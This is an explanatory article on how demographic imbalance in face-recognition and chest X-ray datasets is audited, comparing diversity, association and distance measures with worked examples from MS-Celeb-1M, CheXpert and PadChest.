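# Demographic imbalance in face-recognition and chest X-ray datasets: how it is measured and how it affects model errors

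## What a demographic audit of an image dataset examines

A demographic audit of an image dataset counts the people who appear in it by attributes such as sex, age and race, and by the labels on their images. The auditor then compares these counts with a stated standard, such as equal shares for every group or the make-up of a census or a hospital's patients. What counts as imbalance depends on the standard, so a dataset can meet one standard and fail another. For example, Wang and Deng (2019), in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, released BUPT-Globalface, in which four racial groups appear roughly in proportion to their shares of the world's population, and BUPT-Balancedface, in which the four groups have equal shares.

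Researchers use large public image datasets to train and test programs that recognise faces or look for disease in chest X-rays. They reuse a few of these datasets many times, often with little information about who is in them. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 200 datasets from research on algorithmic fairness and described a "documentation debt", in which some facts about a dataset are missing and others exist but never reach the people who need them. One of their examples is the BUPT datasets, which Wang and Deng presented as only the second face resource with race labels when at least four others were already available.

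### How a face-recognition system works

A face-recognition system first finds the face in a photo and crops it to a standard size. A neural network, a program whose numerical settings come from training on examples, then converts the crop into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) uses 128 numbers, and the widely used *ArcFace* method (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses 512. Training moves embeddings of the same person's photos close together and those of different people apart.

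FaceNet scales every embedding to length one, so each face becomes a point on a sphere. The squared distance between two faces, D = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖², ranges from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones, and the system treats two faces as a match when D is at or below a chosen threshold. In one example from Schroff and colleagues, with photos in varied poses and lighting, a threshold of 1.1 classifies every pair correctly. Other systems use the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which rises with similarity. Since D = 2 − 2 cos θ, a distance threshold of 1.1 is equivalent to a cosine threshold of 0.45.

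A phone that checks its owner's face makes one comparison (verification), while a police search compares one photo with every face in a database (identification). In both cases, the system usually hasn't been trained on the people it compares. ArcFace, for example, learns by sorting training photos into one class per person. After training, its developers discard the part that does the sorting and keep the part that produces embeddings.

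Programs that label a face with a gender or an expression work differently. They choose from a fixed set of labels, such as "happy" and "sad", for a single photo, without comparing it to a second one. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that critics of face recognition kept citing two studies of gender classifiers that had not tested recognition. A gender classifier's high error rates for Black women do not show whether a recognition system confuses two Black women with each other. Testing that requires comparing faces.

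### How a chest radiograph classifier works

A chest X-ray classifier, like the gender classifier but unlike the recognition system, has a fixed set of possible answers. Specialists cannot re-read hundreds of thousands of images, so the makers of the large datasets use software to extract labels from radiologists' original reports.

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that labels chest X-rays from their radiology reports. The program searches the summary section of each report for phrases on a list that radiologists compiled. It classes each mention as positive, negative ("no pleural effusion") or uncertain ("cannot exclude pneumothorax"), then combines the mentions into 14 labels: twelve abnormalities, "support devices" such as tubes, and "no finding". One positive mention makes a label positive, and the label for an abnormality that the report never mentions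 stays blank. "No finding" is positive when no abnormality is positive or uncertain.

The network trains on the images with these labels, and for a new image it gives 14 scores between 0 and 1, one per label. Someone must set a threshold to turn each score into a yes or no. The labels contain errors, which affect any error rate calculated from them. Irvin and colleagues checked their labelling program against 1,000 reports that two radiologists had read. Its F1, a 0-to-1 score that penalises both missed and false mentions, averaged 0.948 across the 14 labels. The lowest score was 0.769, for "No finding", the label that studies of underdiagnosis depend on. The earlier text-mining method in *ChestX-ray8*, by Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), found only 40% of the reports of a mass in that paper's own check, which included just 15 such reports.

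### Training sets and test sets

Developers train a network on one set of images and measure its errors on a held-back test set. If the training set contains few people from a group, the model may be less accurate for that group. Training does little to spread those people's embeddings apart, so strangers from the group can end up near each other. Wang and Deng measured this crowding in a network trained with ArcFace on CASIA-WebFace, an older collection in which 85% of the photos show Caucasians. The average angle between one person's embeddings and those of the nearest other person was 67.7 degrees for Caucasians and 55.3 for Asians. This difference is consistent with the explanation, but results from one network and one training set are not enough to rule out causes other than scarcity.

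Imbalance in a test set hides a model's weakness on an underrepresented group without changing the model itself. Suppose a system errs on 2% of comparisons in one group and 10% in another. If the second group accounts for a tenth of the comparisons, the overall error rate is 2.8%, whereas with equal shares it is 6%.

The two problems tend to occur together, because developers often draw their training and test sets from the same source. FaceNet's main test set was about a million images with the same distribution as its training images, though of different people. Wang and Deng argue that such a test rewards methods for improving results on the most common faces. Very high scores also make it hard to compare groups. FaceNet reached 99.63% on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), for years the standard test. On LFW's 6,000 pairs of photos, that is about 22 mistakes, too few to compare between groups.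 In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018), Wang, Deng and colleagues therefore built a test with equal groups and deliberately difficult pairs. They found error rates on African faces about twice those on Caucasian faces.

### Unequal shares and uneven labels

*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of imbalance. One is representational imbalance, in which groups have unequal shares of a dataset, regardless of how the images are labeled. Examples are a face collection that is 45% white, 45% Black and 10% Indian, and a radiograph collection in which most patients are over 60 and few are under 30.

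Group-label association means that a group appears more often under one label than under others. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues call this stereotypical bias, and give the example of women being overrepresented among the "happy" photos in datasets used to train facial-expression classifiers. A chest X-ray dataset could likewise contain 1,000 images of women and 1,000 of men, with 50 of the women's images and 150 of the men's labelled as showing pneumothorax (air around the lung). Although the dataset has equal numbers of women and men, a classifier could improve its score by treating signs of a male body as a hint of disease, and would then miss more cases in women. Some diseases really are more common in one sex or age group, so an association in the data may reflect a real difference between patients.

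In a face-recognition training set, the label is a person's identity, and each person normally belongs to one group. Measuring the association between group and label is therefore not useful, so an auditor measures each group's share of the data instead. Demographic attributes can still be correlated with each other. *SensitiveLoss* (2020) reports that in the racially balanced test set of Wang and colleagues, women are under 10% of the African part and about 35% of the other three. Wang and colleagues' own earlier check, which used commercial software to estimate gender, found no significant difference between the parts. If the later count is right, comparing African with Caucasian faces in that set partly compares a mostly male group with a more mixed one.

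### People, images and cases

A group's share of a dataset is ambiguous until the auditor specifies whether it is a share of people or of images. BUPT-Balancedface is balanced by people, with 7,000 in each of its four groups, but not by images. *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2* (2023) counts 326,000 images of Caucasians and 275,000 of Indians, or about 47 per person against 39. *SensitiveLoss* gives the same low figure but assigns it to the Asian group, so the sources disagree about which group has fewer images.

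A group's shares of the patients, images and diseased cases can differ more in radiograph datasets, because sicker patients come back for more images. For example, a hypothetical hospital might have 1,000 women and 1,000 men on file, with three images of each woman and four of each man. If 90 of the women's images and 200 of the men's show pneumonia, women make up 50% of the patients, 43% of the images and 31% of the images showing pneumonia.

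The relevant count depends on what the dataset is used for. In face recognition, the number of people limits how many differences between faces a network can learn, and the number of photos per person limits how much it can learn about the way one face changes with age, pose and lighting. A disease classifier needs diseased cases, which can be scarce even in a large dataset. CheXpert (Irvin et al.) has 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, but only 4,576 examinations in its training set are labeled positive for pneumonia. A demographic group that made up 5% of those examinations would have about 230.

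An audit of a face-recognition test set also counts comparisons, which are pairs of images. In the balanced test set of Wang and colleagues, each group has about 10,000 images, which form about 14,000 pairs of the same person and 50 million pairs of different people. The estimate of how often the system rejects a true match is therefore based on far fewer comparisons than the estimate of how often it accepts a false one.

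### The collections that recur

Seven collections of faces appear again and again in this research:

- MS-Celeb-1M has about 10 million web photos of 100,000 celebrities. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *MS-Celeb-1M*, held that the sheer scale of their celebrity list guaranteed its diversity; Wang and Deng later obtained only about 2,000 Indian and 5,000 Asian people from the collection.
- MS1MV2 is a cleaned version of it by Deng and colleagues, with 5.8 million images of 85,000 people.
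- VGGFace2, by Cao, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *VGGFace2*, has 3.31 million images of 9,131 people from Google Image Search, about 363 for each.
- LFW is a test set of 13,233 images of 5,749 people.
- BUPT-Balancedface, a training set, has 1.3 million images of 28,000 people in four groups, which its makers call Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African.
- RFW (Racial Faces in-the-Wild) is the balanced test set of Wang and colleagues, with about 3,000 people in each of the same four groups. Researchers still use it with BUPT-Balancedface, as in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026), which first had to correct a few people whom RFW had placed in more than one group.
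- FairFace, by Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, has 108,501 Flickr images with labels for gender, age and seven racial groups. It trains programs that estimate these attributes, and auditors use such programs to count other collections.

Four collections of chest radiographs recur in the same way:

- ChestX-ray14 is the fourteen-label successor to ChestX-ray8, for which Wang and colleagues took 108,948 images of 32,717 patients from the archive of the US National Institutes of Health.
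- CheXpert comes from Stanford Hospital and covers the years 2002 to 2017.
- MIMIC-CXR is another of the largest public collections. According to Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025), in *In the Picture*, it and CheXpert are among the few that record race or ethnicity.
- PadChest, by Bustos (2019), in *PadChest*, has more than 160,000 images of 67,000 patients at a Spanish hospital. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports, and a neural network labelled the rest.

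### What each kind of study can show

A demographic count shows which groups are in a dataset and how their images are labeled. It doesn't directly measure model errors, and a group with a small share of the dataset may still have enough images for a model to do well on it.

Tests of finished systems run existing systems on images of people whose demographic group is recorded and compare the error rates between groups. Grother and colleagues did this with 189 algorithms and 18.27 million images. Such a test measures the gap in error rates that travellers or patients would face. It is weak evidence about the cause of the gap, because the tester often does not know what images a developer trained on, and the systems also differ in many other ways.

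To find the cause of an error gap between groups, researchers have to change the training data. They train the same network several times with different group shares and test every version on the same images, so that they can attribute a change in the gap to the change in the data. But adding images of one group also makes the dataset larger, and if researchers remove images of another group to keep the size constant, they have changed two groups at once. Each result also comes from one network and one dataset, usually much smaller than one a company would use. Even so, these experiments can contradict what researchers would expect from counting images. For example, Wang and Deng trained a network on equal numbers of people from each group and found that it was still worse at telling non-Caucasian faces apart.

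## Formulas that measure imbalance in a dataset

An audit that counts six groups produces six percentages, and it is hard to say which of two such lists is more unequal. Auditors therefore use formulas that reduce each list to one number. Every formula loses some information, so two formulas can rank the same datasets in different orders.

MS-Celeb-1M can show how the formulas differ. Using a classifier's predictions of sex and ethnicity, *SensitiveLoss* estimates that the dataset is 52.4% Caucasian men, 19.2% Caucasian women, 12.1% African or Indian men, 3.9% African or Indian women, 7.7% Asian men and 4.5% Asian women. The shares add up to 99.8% because of rounding, but the gap is too small to matter for the results below.

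Most of the formulas come from other fields, such as ecology, where researchers measure how many species live in a forest and whether a few of them make up most of the animals. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues collected 17 measures and sorted them by the kind of imbalance they detect. Measures of unequal shares can reflect richness (how many groups appear), evenness (how similar their shares are), dominance (how large the largest group is) or a mixture of these. Measures of group-label association are either global, giving one number for the whole dataset, or local, giving one for each pairing of a group with a label.

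### Measures of unequal shares

In these formulas, p is a group's share of the dataset, Σ is a sum over the groups, ln is the natural logarithm, and R is the number of groups that appear.

| Measure | Formula | Range | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness, R | number of groups with at least one image | 1 to the number of groups on the auditor's list | 6 |
| Shannon entropy, H | −Σ p ln p | 0 to ln R | 1.38 |
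| Shannon evenness | H / ln R | 0 to 1 | 0.77 |
| Effective number of groups | e^H | 1 to R | 4.0 |
| Simpson's index, D | Σ p² | 1/R to 1 | 0.34 |
| Reciprocal Simpson | 1/D | 1 to R | 3.0 |
| Imbalance ratio | largest p / smallest p | 1 to infinity | 13 |
| Berger-Parker index | largest p | 1/R to 1 | 0.52 |

Richness, the number of groups present in a dataset, is the simplest measure and the most likely to mislead, because it ignores how many photos each group has. MS-Celeb-1M has a richness of 6, and it would still have a richness of 6 if Asian women appeared in only one photo out of ten million.

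Shannon entropy measures how uncertain one would be about the group of an image drawn at random. It is zero when all images belong to one group and reaches its maximum, ln R, when all R groups are the same size. MS-Celeb-1M has an entropy of 1.38 out of a possible 1.79. This value is hard to interpret by itself, and it depends on the base of the logarithm.

The effective number of groups solves this problem by converting entropy into a number of groups. A dataset with k equal groups has an entropy of ln k, so raising e to the power of the entropy gives k. MS-Celeb-1M has an effective number of 4.0, so by this measure it is as diverse as a dataset with four equal groups. But a dataset with four equal groups and nobody from the other two would also score 4.0, so the effective number cannot distinguish a dataset that leaves out two groups from one that includes all six.

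Evenness does distinguish the collection with four equal groups, which scores 1, from MS-Celeb-1M, which scores 0.77. But because it divides by the logarithm of the number of groups present, it can rise when a group disappears. If every African and Indian woman is deleted from MS-Celeb-1M, the effective number falls from 4.0 to 3.5, as it should, but evenness rises from 0.77 to 0.78 because the five remaining groups are slightly more alike in size. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) varied the make-up of a dataset in steps and saw a similar abrupt change in evenness when a group disappeared. With only one group left, evenness is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

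Simpson's index, D, is the probability that two images drawn at random with replacement come from the same group. For MS-Celeb-1M it is 0.34. Some papers instead report 1 − D, the probability that the two images come from different groups (0.66), and others report 1/D, which ranges from 1 to R like the effective number. Here 1/D is 3.0, one group lower than the entropy-based figure, because Simpson's index squares each group's share, which makes small shares very small. African and Indian women contribute about 9% of the dataset's entropy but less than 0.5% of its Simpson's index. The entropy-based figure is therefore better for an auditor who cares mainly about the smallest groups.

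The imbalance ratio depends only on the largest and smallest groups. If the largest of six groups has 52.4% of the dataset and the smallest has 3.9%, the ratio is 13 however the other four divide the remainder. Those four could have about 11% each, for an effective number of 4.2, or one could have 32% and the other three 3.9% each, for an effective number of 3.4. The ratio also becomes infinite if a group on the list is absent from the dataset. If the auditor leaves absent groups out of the calculation, deleting the smallest group improves the score.

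The Berger-Parker index depends only on the largest group's share of the dataset. A value of 0.52 could describe a dataset with two nearly equal groups, or one in which five small groups share the remaining 48%. The index is still useful in a short summary because readers can understand it without a formula.

Ecologists usually correct these measures for sample size because they observe only some of the animals in a habitat. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues omit this correction. They argue that the dataset's composition matters more than that of the population it was drawn from, because a network trains on the dataset itself. The correction would also make small datasets look less biased than they are.

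### Measures of group-label association

The hypothetical chest X-ray dataset from earlier, with equal numbers of images of women and men, has no imbalance by any measure in the table above. Its problem is in the labels:

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Men | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Pearson's chi-squared statistic compares the count in each cell with the count expected if sex and label were unrelated. A tenth of all images show pneumothorax, so the expected counts are 100 for women and 100 for men with pneumothorax, and 900 for each sex without it. Each cell contributes the squared difference between its actual and expected counts, divided by the expected count. The four contributions add up to χ² = 25 + 25 + 2.8 + 2.8 = 55.6.

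Chi-squared has no upper limit that would make 55.6 meaningful, and it grows with the dataset. Doubling every cell doubles it to 111, although the association is the same. For this reason *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* does not accept it as a measure of the size of an effect. Cramér's V removes the dependence on size:

V = √( (χ²/n) / min(G − 1, Y − 1) )

Here n is the number of images, G the number of groups and Y the number of labels. V is 0 when group and label are unrelated and 1 when the association is as strong as possible. For the table, V is √(55.6/2,000), or about 0.17.

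The usual thresholds for V come from the statistician Jacob Cohen. When either variable has only two values, *Cancer prevention and interception studies registered in ClinicalTrials.gov* treats an association as small from 0.10, moderate from 0.30 and large from 0.50. For larger tables, one divides these thresholds by the square root of min(G − 1, Y − 1). With seven racial groups and seven facial expressions, they become 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues instead give 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 as upper limits, so they would class a V of 0.17 in a two-by-two table as moderate, while the more common reading would class it as small. *Investigating identification disparities in forensic anthropology casework* calls such thresholds "relatively arbitrary" when there are no comparable studies to set them against.

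Describing a value of V with a word such as "small" is especially misleading for rare diseases. In the table, men have three times as many pneumothorax images as women. Even if all 200 of these images were of men, V would be only 0.33, because most of the men's images, like all of the women's, would still show no pneumothorax. In general, with two equal groups and a label that applies to a fraction q of the images, V cannot exceed √(q/(1 − q)).

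Real radiograph labels can be far rarer than one in ten. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained pneumothorax classifiers on about 86,000 images from PadChest. The pneumothorax label appears on 110 of 42,823 images of women and 196 of 43,625 images of men, so it is about 1.7 times as common in men. V for these counts is 0.016, far below the threshold for a small association, and it would be only 0.06 even if every case were male. Reporting only that V is negligible would therefore hide a difference that a classifier could learn.

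V works better where labels are common. In *Less can be more*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024) counted the men and women in AffectNet, a large collection of faces labelled by expression. Women are 50.5% of its training images, so the effective number of groups is 2.000. But women are 60% of the "happy" faces and 28% of the "angry" ones, and V is 0.19.

Normalised mutual information asks how much knowing the group tells one about the label, again in terms of entropy. In the version that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use, the formula is

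NMI = Σ p(g,y) ln[ p(g,y) / (p(g) p(y)) ] / ( −Σ p(g,y) ln p(g,y) )

where p(g,y) is the share of all images that have both group g and label y. It runs from 0 to 1, but its values are low in practice. For the pneumothorax table it is 0.014, about a twelfth of V. The reason is that mutual information grows roughly with the square of V when an association is weak, so a moderate tilt looks like almost nothing. Other authors divide by a different entropy and get a different number from the same table, which makes published values hard to compare.

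Theil's U divides the same mutual information by the entropy of one of the two variables, so its value depends on which variable is chosen. In the table, knowing the sex removes 4.5% of the uncertainty about the label, while knowing the label removes 2.1% of the uncertainty about the sex.

### Measures for a single group and label

Unlike a global measure, two local measures show which group is underrepresented in which label. Both range from −1 for the greatest possible shortage to 1 for the greatest possible excess, with 0 meaning no association.

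Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) takes the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and the expected share of a cell, and divides it by the negative logarithm of the actual share:

NPMI = ln[ p(g,y) / (p(g) p(y)) ] / ( −ln p(g,y) )

Ducher's Z starts from the difference between the two shares instead. If the cell has fewer images than expected, Z is the shortfall as a fraction of the largest shortfall that the row and column totals allow:

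Z = (actual share − expected share) / (expected share − smallest possible share)

The smallest possible share is zero or, if it is larger, the amount by which p(g) and p(y) together exceed 1.

If the cell has more images than expected, Z is the excess as a fraction of the largest possible excess. The largest possible share is the smaller of p(g) and p(y), so the denominator is that value minus the expected share. The pneumothorax table has 50 images of women with the disease, where 100 would be expected. The cell could be empty, so the shortfall is half the largest possible and Z is −0.5. For men with pneumothorax, Z is +0.5.

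The two measures differ most when a cell is nearly empty. Suppose the dataset keeps its 200 pneumothorax images and its equal numbers of women and men, but fewer and fewer of the pneumothorax images are of women:

| Pneumothorax images of women | NPMI | Ducher's Z |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | −0.19 | −0.50 |
| 10 | −0.43 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −0.61 | −0.99 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |

Removing the last image from the cell changes NPMI by 0.39 and Z by 0.01. As the cell empties, both logarithms in NPMI become very large in magnitude, and their ratio approaches −1 so slowly that it is still far from −1 with one image in two thousand. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found this in FER+, a real dataset with no "disgust" images and very few "fear" images of people aged 70 or over. NPMI was −1 for disgust but −0.22 for fear, which would suggest only a slight shortage of fear images. Z was −1 for disgust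 and −0.90 for fear.

Z can be misleading for small groups. If a dataset had only five patients from some group and a tenth of all patients had the disease, the expected number of cases in that group would be 0.5. More likely than not, the group would have no cases by chance alone, and Z would be −1. An auditor should report the raw count next to Z.

### Which measures agree

To see which of the 17 measures lead to the same conclusion, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues applied them to 20 datasets of facial expressions, which ranged from about 200 laboratory photos to almost 300,000 images from the web. Few of these datasets include demographic labels, so the researchers estimated sex, age and race with the FairFace classifier. They then ranked the datasets by each measure and compared the rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if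 one is the reverse of the other.

Excluding richness and the imbalance ratio, most pairs of measures of unequal shares had a ρ above 0.71, with an average of 0.88. Some of this agreement follows from the formulas. The effective number is e to the power of the entropy, so the two always rank datasets in the same order, as do 1 − D and 1/D. Correlations between different families of measures are more informative. The Berger-Parker index, which uses only the largest share, correlated at 0.85 to 0.96 with the measures that use all the shares. Datasets with one very large group also tended to be uneven in other ways.

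Richness barely correlated with the other measures, since a single image can change it. The imbalance ratio rated datasets with only one group as perfectly balanced, because their largest group is also their smallest and the ratio is therefore 1. This happened for sex in JAFFE, a set of 213 photos of Japanese women, and for race in three other datasets. Where there were many groups, the ratio made nearly every dataset look extremely biased, because some age band or racial group was always close to empty.

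All the global measures of association ranked the datasets almost identically, with no ρ below 0.91. NPMI and Z also ranked cells similarly (ρ = 0.96), but they give very different impressions of how severe a shortage is, so a high rank correlation doesn't show that two measures agree on severity.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues recommend a small set:

- the effective number of groups and Shannon evenness for unequal shares, or the Berger-Parker index alone for a quick summary
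- Cramér's V for association across the whole dataset
- Ducher's Z for single cells.

The first pair is a good choice, and it also determines the number of groups present, so an auditor who reports both measures does not need to report richness separately. The case for V is weaker outside facial expressions. In AffectNet, the most common label covers 47% of the images and the rarest covers 1.3%, while the pneumothorax label in PadChest covers only 0.35%. For labels as rare as pneumothorax, Z or the plain rates in each group are much more informative than V.

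*Biased Heritage*, a later paper by the same group, also found a limit to V when there are several labels. The researchers distorted either one large class ("happy") or two smaller classes in opposite directions ("angry" and "sad"). V was higher for the single class, because chi-squared depends on how many images are out of place. But the trained models were more biased by most of the measures used when two classes had been distorted.

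### Distance from a reference population

A formula that compares a dataset with a reference population, such as a census or a hospital's patients, uses two lists of demographic groups' shares, p for the dataset and r for the reference population.

The chi-squared goodness-of-fit test uses the same recipe as before, with the reference shares supplying the expected counts:

χ² = n Σ (p − r)² / r

The chi-squared statistic is 0 for a perfect match and has no fixed upper limit. It is used to test whether chance could explain the difference between a dataset and a population, and in a large dataset the test almost always rejects chance. For example, if 50.5% of the people in a dataset of 100,000 are men and the population is exactly half male, chi-squared is 10. That is well above the 3.84 at which statisticians conventionally reject chance, even though a difference of half a percentage point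 is negligible. With 1,000 people and the same shares, chi-squared is 0.1. The test also assumes independent draws, and 85 photos of one celebrity violate that assumption.

Total variation does not depend on size. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists:

TV = ½ Σ |p − r|

Total variation distance (TV) is the fraction of the dataset that would have to change groups to match the reference. It runs from 0, when the group shares are identical, to 1, when the dataset and the reference have no group in common. For MS-Celeb-1M and a reference of six equal groups, it is 0.38. *DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) uses 1 − TV to measure similarity between datasets. This index has long been used under other names, for example by archaeologists, who compare the mix of artefacts at different sites to put the sites in date order.

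Total variation can also measure the association between group and label. For each label, *DSAP* compares the group shares among images with that label to those in the rest of the dataset, then averages the distances over all labels. In the PadChest counts, 36% of the images with pneumothorax are of women, compared with 50% of those without, so the distance for that label is 0.14. Unlike V, this distance is not close to zero just because the disease is rare.

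Total variation is weak because it treats all differences of the same size alike. For example, a country's population might be 40% Caucasian men, 40% Caucasian women, and 5% each of four other groups, including Asian women. One dataset has 45% Caucasian men and 35% Caucasian women, and another has 45% Caucasian men and no Asian women. If both otherwise match the country, both have a total variation of 0.05, even though the second leaves out a whole group.

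The Jensen-Shannon distance tells them apart. It compares each list with the average of the two, m = (p + r)/2:

JSD = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ r log₂(r/m) )

The Jensen-Shannon distance ranges from 0 to 1 with base-2 logarithms, while its maximum with natural logarithms is 0.83. The first dataset is at a distance of 0.05 from the country's population and the second is at 0.16, because losing a whole group increases the distance much more than a shift between two large groups.

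This advantage depends on the sum including groups that are missing from one of the lists. Whitney, Baughan and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness in the Medical Imaging and Data Resource*, used the distance to track a large archive of medical images over time, but summed only over groups that appear in both lists. For the dataset without Asian women, this method leaves out the missing group and lowers the distance from 0.16 to 0.03, so the dataset appears closer to the country's population than the one that includes every group. The two methods give the same result when every group appears in both lists.

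Missing records can distort any of these distances. If "not reported" counts as a category, two sources can be far apart merely because one has more missing entries. Whitney and colleagues found this with public case data in which over 40% of entries had no ethnicity. *Beyond demographic tables* proposes a framework for clinical trials that reports completeness alongside the Jensen-Shannon distance. In its tests on simulated groups of patients, the two measures captured independent aspects of data quality.

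A distance also does not show which groups cause it. To identify them, Whitney and colleagues suggest adding a ratio from clinical trials, the participation-to-prevalence ratio, which divides a group's share of the participants by its share of the people with the disease. If population shares replace disease shares, comparing MS-Celeb-1M with the imaginary country gives 1.3 for Caucasian men, 2.4 for African and Indian men and 0.5 for Caucasian women. Caucasian women would therefore be the most underrepresented group, although they are the second largest in the dataset.

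### Balanced and representative are different goals

A dataset is balanced if its groups have equal shares and representative if its shares match those of a stated population. It can be both only if the groups in that population happen to be equal. In the imaginary country the two goals pull far apart:

| Comparison | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M and equal shares | 0.38 | 0.38 |
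| MS-Celeb-1M and the country | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Equal shares and the country | 0.47 | 0.41 |

A perfectly balanced dataset would differ from the country's population about twice as much as MS-Celeb-1M does, so equalising the groups in MS-Celeb-1M to make it fairer would make it less representative of that country.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, point out that researchers use "representative" in two opposing senses. A representative sample can be one that mimics the distribution of the target population or one that covers the whole range of possible inputs, including rare ones. Giving each group an equal share of the dataset is a way to pursue coverage, at least across the groups the auditor has listed.

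Whether a sample should be representative or balanced depends on its purpose. A balanced sample is better for comparing groups because it gives more precise error rates for the smaller ones. Suppose a tester has 10,000 images, each of a different person, to measure error rates in the imaginary country. A representative sample includes 500 Asian women, and if the system errs on 2% of them, the margin of error is about 1.2 percentage points either way. A balanced sample includes 1,667 Asian women, which reduces the margin to about 0.7 points.

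The representative sample directly estimates the average error across the country. If the system errs on 2% of Caucasian people and 10% of everyone else, the true average is 3.6%, but the plain average over a balanced sample is 7.3%. The tester can correct the balanced average by weighting each group's error rate by its share of the population. A balanced test set can therefore serve both purposes if the tester knows those shares.

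Calling a dataset "representative" also requires specifying a population, and there may be several candidates. Whitney and colleagues compared all patients in their archive with the US census, and compared the patients who had tested positive for COVID-19 with national case counts. People who need a chest X-ray are older and sicker than the general public, so a chest X-ray dataset that matched the census by age would not match the patients a hospital would use the classifier on.

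A standard of equal shares depends on how the auditor defines the categories, so it is less neutral than it looks. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) compares the white share of a huge web collection with a baseline of 16%, or one group in six. With the seven racial groups of FairFace, the baseline would be 14%. FairFace also has nine age bands, and equal shares would require as many children under three as people in their twenties. If one merges the men and women in MS-Celeb-1M and counts only its three ethnic groups, evenness drops from 0.77 to 0.72.

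### What shares cannot measure

Measures of evenness use each group's share of the dataset, so they don't reflect the number of people in each group. *SensitiveLoss* lists two face datasets with six exactly equal groups. DemogPairs has 600 people, or 100 per group, and DiveFace has about 24,000, or 4,000 per group. Both have an effective number of 6 and an evenness of 1. MS-Celeb-1M scores worse than both on every measure of evenness, but its smallest group, 3.9% of about 100,000 people, has an estimated 3,900. That is almost as many as each group in DiveFace and 39 times as many as each group in DemogPairs.

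A dataset can be perfectly balanced by sex and by race but badly skewed across combinations of the two. If half the people in a dataset are white men and half are Black women, the effective number is 2 out of 2 for sex and 2 out of 2 for race, but only 2 out of 4 for the combinations, since there are no white women or Black men. One can check for this by comparing the product of the separate effective numbers with the effective number for the combinations, which are equal if the attributes are unrelated. In MS-Celeb-1M, the effective number is 1.80 for sex and 2.20 for ethnicity, and their product, 3.97, is almost exactly the effective number for all six combinations. In the dataset of white men and Black women, the product is 4, twice the effective number for the combinations.

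Treating each combination of attributes as its own group, as *DSAP* does, solves this problem, but the number of groups grows quickly. FairFace's two sexes, seven racial groups and nine age bands make 126 combinations. One of the 20 expression datasets has only 210 images, fewer than two per combination on average, so most of the missing combinations would result more from the dataset's small size than from who collected it or how.

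Shares also don't measure how varied the images within a group are. The Vendi score, which Sourget and colleagues tested on PadChest, is meant to include this variety. It is an effective number calculated from the eigenvalues of a table of how similar each image is to every other. If all images within a group were identical and images from different groups had nothing in common, the score would equal the effective number of groups. With real images, it also rises when a group's members differ from one another.

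The diversity score depends heavily on how similarity is defined. When Sourget and colleagues compared raw pixels, the full set of training images scored 2.96 and the women's images alone scored 3.09, which would imply that adding men's images made the set less diverse. When they compared edges and outlines instead, the full set scored higher than the women's images, and both scores were above 27. Neither version predicted well which training set would produce the best classifier, but the comparison covered only five training sets, too few for a firm conclusion.

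The researchers also asked a radiology resident what makes a chest X-ray dataset diverse. The resident first named the scanner, because different machines process images differently. Two scanners produced almost equal shares of PadChest's training images, but 270 of the 306 pneumothorax images are from the Philips machine. Ducher's Z is +0.77 for that scanner and pneumothorax, compared with +0.27 for men and pneumothorax. An audit that counted only sex, age and race would miss the link between scanner and pneumothorax.

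## Where the group labels come from and how their errors change the count

Before auditors can count groups, a person or program has to assign each individual to one. The label can come from the individual, a form, an annotator looking at the photo, or a neural network, and these sources measure different things. A woman with an Ethiopian mother and an Italian father might call herself mixed, appear in hospital records as Black, and look Middle Eastern to an annotator. Three audits of the same photos could put her in three different groups because they used different label sources, even if no one made a clerical error.

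### Self-report and hospital records

Self-reported labels record how people identify, which nobody else can observe directly. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023) recommend self-reports for studying how a model treats people of a given identity, and labels from outside annotators for studying how it handles different appearances. Most large web collections have no self-reports, because their makers never contacted the people in the photos.

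Hospital records usually give sex and age, but many collections have no race entries. Where race is recorded, it may be the patient's own answer or a clerk's guess, and a released dataset may not show which. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, cite research showing that race estimates in medical records are less consistent for some groups than for others, so an audit based on them can be accurate for one group and poor for another.

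### Annotators' judgement of appearance

Annotators record which group a person appears to belong to. For FairFace, Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each face to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and accepted any answer that at least two of them gave. If all three gave different answers, the researchers showed the face to three more workers, and discarded it if those three also disagreed. They then trained a classifier on the labels and rechecked by hand the images where its predictions differed from the workers' labels.

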